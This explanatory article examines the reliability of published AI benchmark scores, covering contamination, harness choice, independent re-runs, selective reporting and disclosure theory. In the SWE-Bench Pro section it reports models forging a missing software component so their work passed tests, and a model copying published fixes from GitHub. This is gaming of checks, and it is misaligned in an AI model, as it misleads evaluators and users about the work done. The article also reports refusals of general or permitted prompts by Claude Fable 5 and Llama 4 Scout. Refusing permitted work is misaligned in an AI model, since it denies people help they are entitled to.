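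For GPT-6 Astra, the known figures are an index of 44 and the launch-day rate of 51%. If both belong to the same effort setting, its accuracy *c* satisfies

*c* − 0.51 × (100 − *c*) = 44,

which gives about 63% correct and 19% wrong. The table adds an invented model that knows less and declines more often.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or declined | Wrong ÷ not correct | Wrong ÷ all questions |
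|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra (estimate) | 63% | 19% | 18% | 51% | 19% |
| Invented cautious model | 40% | 27% | 33% | 45% | 27% |

The invented model has the best hallucination rate by Artificial Analysis's definition and the worst if the rate is calculated over all questions. When it answers, it is wrong about 40% of the time, compared with 26% for Fable 5.1. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's chart, at 1%. A model can reach such a rate while knowing very little if it almost never guesses.

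Changing the denominator brings Astra's 51% down to about 19%. The remaining gap between that and OpenAI's 4.2% must come from other differences, such as the questions asked and what counts as an error.

OpenAI has also used other measures under the same heading. According to the news site Aigazine, the GPT-5.2 system card reported that 0.8% of the model's claims were wrong and that 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The second rate can be much higher because a response usually contains many claims. A company whose staff check each fact might prefer the first figure, while a company that sends whole answers to customers needs the second.

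### Changes in the test set

Evaluators who report results on the same benchmark do not always run the same questions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, but OpenAI ran only 477 of them for its o3 and o4-mini models because of trouble with the test infrastructure. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives results on 484, and Liu and Han could use 492. Such omissions have a limited effect on scores. A model that solves 70% of 477 problems would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on all 500, depending on how it did on the missing 23. A benchmark's questions can also change while its name stays the same. Artificial Analysis now labels its hallucination test version 1.1, so the rates of 51% and 59% for the two Astra models may not come from identical tests.

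A more serious problem arises when the questions no longer measure the intended skill. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI gave two reasons for abandoning a benchmark it had helped create. One was that experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that o3 could not solve consistently in 64 runs and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one case, the hidden tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned.

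The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about each problem for up to 15 turns. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description. GPT-5 had seen the solutions, so it could have revealed them. A second model checked the strongest cases for such leaks, and OpenAI's staff then reviewed those cases by hand. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

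Later results support this decision. If the 82 flawed problems were unsolvable, a perfect programmer could score at most 84%. But in Liu and Han's runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code passed about 458 of 492 tasks, or 93%, so it must have passed at least 40 of the flawed ones. The model had no internet access, so it either remembered the fixes or correctly guessed unwritten requirements, and the benchmark was not meant to measure either.

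The Decoder suggested that OpenAI might also have had a strategic motive, because a contaminated benchmark can make rivals, especially open models, look better. This is possible, but OpenAI reported contamination in its own model too and published examples that others can examine. Epoch AI, which still runs the benchmark, now labels it "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

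Dan and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI, the company that released SWE-Bench Pro, then repaired 391 of its tasks and removed 89. They had found some errors that raised scores and others that lowered them. One leading model had passed 351 tasks by copying published solutions word for word from GitHub, and it passed only 237 of them once GitHub was blocked. Some models that could not download a missing software component forged one. Their work passed in the original test environment but failed when Dan and colleagues graded it on a clean machine. The old grader had wrongly failed 44 runs because the model had edited a file that the grader also needed to change.

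Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of tasks on the repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. A score labeled only "SWE-Bench Pro" could therefore come from either of two very different tests. The repairs cannot stop a model from remembering solutions that were public before it was trained. Dan and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that small differences among the top systems no longer reflect capability. The benchmark still distinguishes among cheaper models, particularly on 51 hard tasks where scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

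### One harness for all, or the best for each

Evaluators disagree about which harness makes a comparison fair. Those who favour a common one want the model to be the only thing that differs. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, tests all models on its public dashboard with a uniform set-up, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Epoch AI warns that building a special harness for each model encourages developers to tune it to the benchmark. The survey of agent systems found that developers' own coding scores exceed the best results from open harnesses by 2–4%. It attributed the gap to choices such as generating several solutions and selecting one, or using more computation, but did not test this explanation experimentally. Customers may not get those extras.

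The opposing view is that a common harness leaves out much of what people buy. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, notes that giving every model the same instructions is important for fairness but doesn't measure the quality of the different harnesses. A common harness can also favor some models over others. If an evaluator had picked OpenCode for every model, Qwen3.8-27B would have lost eight or nine points on the larger set of tasks and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash none. Liu and Han also cite research in which models trained to work in one harness lost as much as 29 points when moved to another.

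A developer's own harness does not always help much, however. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about two points higher in Claude Code than in the other two harnesses on the larger set, and no higher on the 45 hardest tasks. Publishing both kinds of score is a reasonable compromise when the gap is large, as it was for Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends testing a model in several harnesses to learn about the model itself, but testing a particular combination of model and harness if that combination is what will be used. A company buying a finished coding assistant therefore needs scores for the assistant as sold, including its default effort setting. A company that plans to build its own software around a model would learn more from testing the candidates in at least two harnesses, with a repeat run of each. If the same candidate wins every time, the company doesn't need to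 decide which harness is fairer.

Detecting small differences requires a large test. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks detects a 13-point difference between two harnesses only about half the time. With 445 tasks, an evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about five points.

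## Independent re-runs of developers' scores

Repeating a test is the most direct way to check a developer's published score. The results range from close agreement to gaps of more than 30 points, and much depends on whether both sides tested the same system in the same way. Because the harness or host can change a score so much, a lower independent result does not necessarily mean the developer exaggerated.

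### Close agreement on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI checked eight companies' published scores on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions. For each company, it chose the best model that it had also tested itself.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
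| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch divided each difference by its standard error and looked for results beyond the usual significance threshold of 1.96 in either direction. No model's result exceeded 1.0. Epoch concluded that most published scores closely match its own and that systematic overestimation is rare.

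However, the test was unlikely to detect a small overstatement. With these standard errors, a published score had to differ from the re-run score by about 4 to 6 points for the difference to be statistically significant. If a company inflated its score by 2 points, a check with a standard error of 2.7 would detect it only about one time in nine.

The standard errors are also too large for comparing the developer's score with Epoch's, because they include error from the choice of questions. Both used the same questions, so that error cancels in the difference between their scores. Only the variation between runs and any difference in set-up remain.

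Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed, and that row does not belong in a test of developers' honesty. Of the seven scores that developers did publish, six are higher than Epoch's, and the average difference is 1.1 points. If each developer's score were equally likely to be above or below Epoch's, at least six of the seven would be higher about 6% of the time. The sizes of the differences are more informative. They vary by only about one point, much less than the standard errors would suggest, and give a 95% range of roughly 0.2 to 2.1 points for the average.

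Published scores on this test are therefore probably too high by about two questions in 198. The evidence is thin, with one model per company on a single benchmark, and including Mistral lowers the average gap to 0.7, which chance could easily produce. A gap of this size doesn't imply dishonesty, because a developer that tries several settings and reports the best will usually score a little higher than an outsider who runs one.

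Independent results can also differ from each other by as much as they differ from the developer's. In *GPQA-Diamond Benchmark Results*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reported that two Gemini scores came out 3 to 4 points lower than Google's, both in the user's own runs and at Artificial Analysis. One of the two was the 86.4% in the table, for which Epoch's result was only 1.6 points lower. A single forum post is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to treat Epoch's figures as exact.

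Reuel and colleagues found that about half of the directly comparable scores in their database differ by more than 5 points. The agreement on GPQA Diamond is consistent with this finding because the database covers many more benchmarks and sources.

### When the outsider's score is too low

A much larger gap appeared for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists it at 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified, but it scored 26% on the benchmark's public leaderboard.

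Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, looked for the cause in the logs of the leaderboard run. The model had called a file-editing tool, "apply_patch", 860 times, although the harness did not contain one. Mavrin took this as a sign that OpenAI had trained the model with such a tool. To find others, Mavrin gave the smaller model snippets of reasoning without defining any tools and recorded which tools it tried to use. When asked to list its tools, the model also named more than 170, and Mavrin discarded those it described but never called. Mavrin then built a harness with the remaining tools and the message format OpenAI had used in training, which other software converts into a more common format.

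With this harness, gpt-oss-20b scored 60.4% on SWE-bench Verified at high effort, against a published 60.7%, and 53.3% at medium effort, against 53.2%. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, it scored 91.7% with tools, against 90.4%.

Mavrin's results are good evidence that the published scores are attainable, though Mavrin knew the target figures while building the harness. In the high-effort coding runs, Mavrin also restarted attempts that hit the text limit until the model finished. OpenAI may not have done the same, so the medium-effort result is stronger evidence. Mavrin did not re-run the larger model, so the claim that the harness explains that model's whole 36-point gap is an extrapolation.

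Another outside test of the same models produced lower scores than OpenAI's on a much simpler benchmark, the knowledge test MMLU. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025) reports 69% for the smaller model and 64% for the larger, while OpenAI's model card reports 85.3% and 90.0% at high reasoning effort. Low effort cannot explain the whole difference, because even OpenAI's low-effort scores are 11 and 22 points above the outside ones.

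We can't tell from the two sets of scores alone who made the mistake, but a problem in the outside study's set-up is at least as likely as an inflated claim. The outside study ranks the larger model below the smaller one, while OpenAI found the opposite at every effort level. Llama 4 Scout also scored low in the outside study because a security feature stopped it from answering the general prompts. Mavrin's successful re-runs of other scores make a set-up problem somewhat more likely.

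Evaluators still need a rule for how far to accommodate a developer. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes one that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet proposed after OpenAI objected to its low ARC-AGI-3 score. Chollet would accept general settings that every API customer can use, if the tester reports them and their cost, but not a harness built for the benchmark. The rule also suits buyers, who can use the same general settings but gain nothing from a benchmark-specific harness.

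### o3 and FrontierMath

In the best-known dispute over a developer's score, the two sides had tested different models. Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, a set of unpublished problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Fortune (2025) reported that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini solved fewer than 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI presented a new model, o3, with a score of 25.2%.

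According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI's involvement in the benchmark became public the same day. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a 50-problem set that Epoch was still completing. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November but received permission only shortly before the o3 launch. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems had not known about the arrangement, and Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open.

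OpenAI released o3 to customers on 16 April 2025. Two days later, Epoch published its own result of about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The smaller o4-mini scored between 15% and 19% in the same tests. A customer who had chosen o3 for mathematics because of the December announcement would have overlooked a cheaper model that did better.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three possible reasons for the gap: OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, more computation or a different set of problems. Epoch had no part in OpenAI's runs, so it could not say which mattered most.

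OpenAI may have used an early version of the benchmark with 180 problems, in which case its score of 25.2% would mean about 45 solved. If Epoch's 290 problems included those 180, a system that solved the same 45 and failed every added problem would still have scored 15.5%. The third explanation, the change of problems, could then account for at most about two thirds of the gap.

Another benchmark provides direct evidence that the model and its computing budget had changed. ARC Prize tested o3 before and after its release on the same private set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the December preview scored 75.7% within the foundation's usual spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).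 At high effort, it returned answers for only 37 of 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because the model tended to return answers to the easier puzzles first.

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, that it had tuned the released model for chat and other products, and that customers could not get the preview's level of computation. It also said it had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but had not directly trained the released model on that dataset.

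ARC Prize measured both versions itself, so OpenAI's reporting cannot explain a drop of at least 22 points. A similar change probably explains much of the fall on FrontierMath. The 25.2% may well have been accurate for the preview, but it was a misleading guide to the product customers later received under the same name. Outsiders cannot repeat the original test, because OpenAI never released the preview.

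### What a successful re-run cannot detect

OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath solutions raised the concern that its models might have learned the answers during training. An ordinary re-run could not settle this, because a model that had learned the answers would give them to an outside tester too, and the two scores would agree. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) points out that searching the training data for phrases that overlap with the test can expose such leaks, but that this requires knowing what the data contained, which outsiders usually do not.

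For FrontierMath, Epoch AI can compare a model's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its results on the rest. A model that had memorised solutions should do better on the first group. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro did worse on that group in the hardest tier, solving 5 of its 28 problems and 10 of the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a similar pattern for GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of the first group and 55% of the second. On the larger and easier part of the benchmark, however, it solved 52% of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the other 53.

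None of these results suggests that the models had memorised many solutions, but the test is not very sensitive. With only 53 withheld solutions, the 10-point difference has a 95% range from about −5 to +25, which is consistent with either no advantage or a large one. The groups may also differ in difficulty, as the reversed result on the hardest tier suggests. The check came too late for the December 2024 claim because the withheld set was still incomplete at that time.

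A re-run also repeats any mistakes in the test itself, so two careful testers can agree on a wrong score when the answer key is wrong. Both o3 results predate the June 2026 revision in which Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12.

Even a correct score on an uncontaminated test may not measure what a buyer needs. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from the AI evaluation group METR, found that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. A model that scores 60% might therefore produce an acceptable fix for only about 30% of the tasks on its first try. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to reviewers' comments, as a human programmer would, so METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what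 they can do.

Keeping a test's problems secret protects it from contamination but makes its relevance harder to judge. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that some FrontierMath problems were unexpectedly easy for AI. A reader who cannot see the problems cannot tell whether a rise from 30% to 60% means that an AI system has improved at mathematics or that it has solved more of the easy problems. A company can often avoid this difficulty by looking at a sample of the tasks before giving a benchmark any weight.

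### Why many scores never get a second test

Cost limits how many scores outsiders can check. Artificial Analysis (2026) spent about $2,200 running Claude Fable 5 through Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. ARC Prize limits each run on its private tests to $10,000 and publishes the score from a single run, which varies more by chance than an average of several runs would. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 exceeded that limit on the 55 private games of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* also announced new standard instructions for future tests. ARC Prize did not retest six earlier models, which would have cost an estimated $40,000, so results from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

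Evaluators sometimes reduce these costs by accepting help from the companies they test. OpenAI gave ARC Prize usage credits for additional testing of the released o3. ARC Prize discloses such support and says donors don't influence its methods or publication dates, a claim consistent with its unflattering o3 results.

Technical problems or lack of time limit some tests. Epoch had to run GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website because its API runs kept timing out. ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 at only one effort level because it had little time (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

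Re-runs of private tests also face legal limits. Epoch may test any model on the problems OpenAI commissioned and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to give another evaluator the questions needed to check its work. To test a closed model, an evaluator must also send its secret questions to the developer's servers. ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to store its questions, but still warns that some may leak over time.

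Several of these problems arose at once when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Filters screened prompts about subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry before they reached the model. The API refused flagged prompts unless the tester had chosen to pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, while Anthropic's own apps switched to Opus 4.8 automatically. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Claude Code noted the switch only in a separate log, so a tester who did not check it could credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

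Testers handled this in different ways. Artificial Analysis, which tested the model before launch in cooperation with Anthropic, counted the substitute answers. It recorded a switch in about 8% of the tasks in its overall index, although Anthropic had put the average at under 5% of users' sessions. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) also used Opus 4.8 as a substitute, because Fable 5 refused so many questions about biology and cybersecurity. The Batch reports that Vals AI published a second set of scores that treated every refusal as a failure:

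| Vals AI's test | Opus 4.8 answers refused questions | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% |

Fable 5 ranked 2nd on GPQA Diamond when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 94th without that fallback. The two scores differed by 37.6 points, so about two fifths of the correct answers behind the higher score came from Opus 4.8. A law firm could reasonably ignore this difference, since the overall index hardly changed and Fable 5 ranked first on Vals AI's legal benchmark. A biology laboratory would need to know both scores and which set-up it was buying.

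ARC Prize did not run its private tests on Fable 5 at launch because Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days, and ARC Prize was unwilling to share its questions on those terms. It did test Claude Opus 5 on its private sets the following month.

### When to accept a published score

A buyer can take a developer's score nearly at face value if the test has fixed questions that a program can mark, the developer tested the version it sells at an effort level customers can select, and the choice does not depend on a few points. Grok 4's published lead over DeepSeek R1 on GPQA Diamond was 16 points, and it still leads clearly in Epoch's re-run. Its 1.1-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is too small to decide a purchase, because it is no larger than the average gap between developers' scores and Epoch's.

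Some tests have a model use tools over many steps. For these, a buyer who plans to use different software from the developer's should ask for the harness and settings, or wait for a re-run under conditions like the buyer's. A score from a preview model, or from computation that customers cannot buy, should not count as a measurement of the product. If a product's safeguards may block the buyer's kind of work, the buyer needs a score on that work with the safeguards on.

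## What can be inferred from results a seller chose to publish

Re-running a benchmark to check a published score reveals nothing about the scores a developer withheld, so a buyer also has to decide what to infer from missing results. Economists studied this problem long before AI benchmarks existed, and their best-known result is that, under certain conditions, a seller gains nothing by withholding information.

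### Why silence should count as bad news

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), Grossman considered a seller who knows how good a product is and may reveal as much or as little as it likes, but may not lie. Paul Milgrom published a similar result the same year.

Suppose AI systems come in three equally common levels of quality, which a benchmark measures exactly as 90, 70 or 50. Buyers pay in proportion to the score they expect. Every seller has run the benchmark and can either publish the score or withhold it.

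1. If all sellers stay silent, buyers expect the average, 70. A seller with 90 does better by publishing.
2. Buyers now know that a silent seller has 70 or 50, so they expect 60. A seller with 70 does better by publishing.
3. Only sellers with 50 are still silent, and buyers expect exactly 50 from them. Silence gains them nothing.

The argument doesn't depend on competition. Grossman's main case is a monopolist that sells to each customer only once. In his example, a box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller states that it contains at least six. Buyers should conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". They assume the worst quality that a vague claim allows. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's note that its scores are the "maximum at any effort" implies that some other effort levels produced lower scores.

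### Which premises fail for benchmarks

Grossman's argument requires sellers' statements to be true and free to make and check. It also requires buyers to know that the seller has the information, and to assume the worst when the seller doesn't disclose it.

False scores are the smallest problem, since most of the developers' scores that Epoch AI re-ran came out close to the published figure. But Grossman counts a claim as truthful even if it is imprecise. By that standard, a jeweller who says a one-ounce diamond weighs at least half an ounce is being truthful, and so is a developer who publishes its best run.

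The cost of testing is a bigger obstacle. Publishing a finished result costs almost nothing, but running the test can cost thousands of dollars, and outsiders can't check a score at all if the developer never released the model, as with the o3 preview. Grossman shows that when quality is too costly to describe or verify, a warranty against some easily observed failure can reveal it instead, because buyers can infer that a seller who refuses to offer a full warranty has a worse product. An AI buyer could ask for a refund if errors on the buyer's own documents exceed an agreed rate. However, Grossman assumes that the chance of failure depends only on the seller's quality. An AI system's errors also depend on how the customer uses it, so a good developer might refuse such a warranty too.

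The premise that buyers know the seller has the result fails most clearly. Outsiders rarely know which tests a developer has run. Suppose that only a share *q* of the sellers in the example have run the benchmark. Those that haven't are silent and have an average quality of 70. Tested sellers with 50 hide among them. The quality that a rational buyer should expect from a silent seller is then

[(1 − *q*) × 70 + (*q* / 3) × 50] / [(1 − *q*) + *q* / 3].

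If every seller has run the test, buyers should expect a score of 50 from a seller that publishes nothing. That rises to 55 if 90% have run it, and to 65 if half have. Sellers with 70 still publish, but when some sellers haven't run the test, one with 50 can gain up to 15 points by hiding its result, even though buyers reason perfectly. Buyers also mark down sellers that never ran the test, from 70 to 65 if half have run it.

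A missing score means more when the test is common. Nearly every developer of a reasoning model runs GPQA Diamond, so a launch post without that score should worry a buyer. A missing score on an obscure benchmark means very little, because no developer runs every benchmark.

### Whether people are sceptical enough

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the last premise in the laboratory. In its game, a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. The theory predicts nearly full disclosure, but senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information.

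The players' stated beliefs help explain why. Senders withheld more when they expected receivers to be lenient, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were too trusting about what they had not been shown, at least until they got repeated feedback. Senders were therefore exploiting a real weakness rather than simply misunderstanding the game.

In the three-quality example, a buyer who stops reasoning at the second step expects a silent seller's product to be worth 60 when it is worth 50. Procurement staff have more at stake than laboratory players and can ask questions. But the finding about feedback is discouraging for buyers of AI, because a hospital that chooses a prediction tool every few years gets little practice and may never learn what the seller left out.

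### The best of several runs

In Grossman's model, the seller has one fixed quality to reveal or hide. But a benchmark score varies from run to run, so a developer can run the test several times and publish the highest result.

Suppose that the scores of separate runs follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. Let Φ(*z*) be the probability that a single run lands no more than *z* standard deviations above the mean. The best of *k* independent runs stays below that level only if all *k* do, which has probability Φ(*z*)^*k*. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the best run, and averaging *z* over that density gives its expected height above the mean, in standard deviations:

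*m*(*k*) = ∫ *z* × *k* × φ(*z*) × Φ(*z*)^(*k* − 1) d*z*,

where φ is the normal density. The expected published score is *μ* + *m*(*k*) × *σ*. The last column below uses a run-to-run spread of 1.5 points.

| Runs made | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Points added if *σ* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 |
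| 50 | 2.25 | 3.4 |

The first few runs add the most to a developer's best score. Publishing the best of five runs raises the score about half as much as publishing the best of fifty. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, choosing the best of two or three would produce a gap about as large as the 1.1 points that separated developers' GPQA Diamond scores from Epoch AI's, although other explanations fit that gap equally well. A developer that has made five runs could publish their average without running the test again. The average is not biased upward, and its standard error would be 0.7 points.

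The *σ* in this formula is the spread between runs on the same questions, not the standard error of a score, which is usually larger.

### Choosing among runs, versions and benchmarks

When a developer chooses among runs of one model, the whole gain is luck, and a customer gets none of it.

Choosing among model versions is different because some versions really are better. Suppose the true scores of five candidate versions have a standard deviation of 2 points, and each version is tested once, with random error that has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5, and the best of the five is on average 2.9 points above the mean. Of that advantage, 2² / 2.5², or 64%, is real, so about 1.9 points come from the model being better and 1.0 from luck. Customers get the 1.9 points only if the developer sells the version that won.

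A developer's choice of which benchmark results to publish can mislead buyers even when every published score is exact. Two models might be equally good on average over ten benchmarks, with gaps between them that have a standard deviation of 4 points. If one developer publishes only the five results where its model compares best, the model will show an average lead of about 3 points. An outsider who re-runs those five tests will confirm the lead. Buyers would need the other five results, where the model trails by about 3 points, to see that the two are equal on average.

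Developers can also write the tests themselves. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of BioMysteryBench, a biology test that Anthropic built and then used to present Claude Fable 5. A company may well build a test because no good one exists, but it also knows how its model performs before deciding whether to publish.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

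The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million of these comparisons and found that some companies had tested many unreleased variants under false names before publishing a rating for one.

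"The Leaderboard Illusion" sampled Chatbot Arena contests from January to March 2025 and counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images. The paper discloses that eight of its thirteen authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

It is less clear how much the practice raised ratings. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect but reported it inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in a summary and about 50 points from twenty in the main text. According to the best-of-*k* formula, the first figure requires a standard deviation of 65 points between variants and the second requires 27, so they can't describe the same set-up. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers chose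 the spread arbitrarily. It puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

That figure implies a spread of only about 5 points. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, chance alone produces an error of about 6 points, so LMArena's estimate is roughly what a company would gain by picking the luckiest of many equally good variants. If the variants really differed, the gain would be larger, but part of it would reflect real differences in quality. An 11-point lead is also small, equivalent to winning about 51.6% of votes against an otherwise equal model.

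Singh and colleagues also tried the practice themselves. They entered two identical copies of one Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. LMArena correctly replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap and that the gap is ordinary noise, but a company that can discard the lower rating benefits from that noise. The experiment shows that the advantage exists, but with only one pair of each kind, it gives a poor estimate of its size.

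LMArena's better defence is that visitors keep voting after a model's release, so the bias fades, though a buyer who reads the leaderboard on launch day sees all of it. If a model was chosen based on 2,000 votes and those votes still count, half the bias remains after 2,000 new votes. LMArena has promised to label ratings "provisional" until they have 2,000 new votes when a company has tested more than ten variants in parallel.

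Fresh votes do not remove every advantage of testing private variants, because those variants also collect visitors' prompts, which the developer can use for training. Singh and colleagues trained a model on data mixtures with different amounts of Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that imitates the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and that a language model judges the answers, so the gain may not carry over to the leaderboard. If some of the gain does carry over, it will persist in fresh votes from people with the same tastes.

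The two sides also disagree about access. Singh and colleagues say that only certain companies knew they could test many variants. LMArena says its policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many models as capacity allows. For readers of the ratings, this disagreement matters less than the fact that some ratings were never published.

### Llama 4

Meta ran its private tests just before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. In the launch text, which Willison reproduces, Meta cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena" for its Maverick model. That version took second place, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. The version that developers could download was a different one.

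LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests, and The Decoder observed that the experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison, LMArena said that Meta should have said more clearly that the model was "customized" to please human voters. The downloadable version then ranked 32nd on the leaderboard, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

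Meta's claim was literally true. The heise online article *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Meta had labelled the model "experimental" and that the leaderboard did not specifically forbid customised versions. Meta told The Verge that it experiments with all kinds of variants. A buyer as sceptical as Grossman's would have asked why Meta quoted a rating only for the experimental version, and concluded that the ordinary one did worse.

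A more serious accusation was that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reports that Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, called this "simply not true". In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better numbers.

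Al-Dahle had denied training on test questions, and LeCun described choosing among versions, so both statements can be true, although some headlines treated LeCun's as a confession that contradicted Meta's denial. His remark calls for some caution because he was leaving after a public falling-out, but it fits what LMArena had already found. If the team did choose a different version for each row, no single model had all the scores in Meta's table.

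Nobody outside Meta and LMArena knows how the 27 variants scored, so outsiders cannot calculate the size of the selection effect. Measuring such an effect requires a field where somebody kept a full record of the results.

### Antidepressant trials, where the full record survived

American drug companies must register with the Food and Drug Administration any trial they intend to use in an application for approval, and must state in advance how they will analyse the data. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues used the agency's files to trace 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and then searched medical journals for each trial.

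| FDA's judgement | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |

A doctor who read the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently successful, but the FDA judged 38 of 74 trials (51%) successful.

Turner and colleagues also compared effect sizes, meaning the difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation of patients' results. The average was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the published figure was 32% higher. The drugs still beat the placebo, but by less than doctors had reason to believe from the journals.

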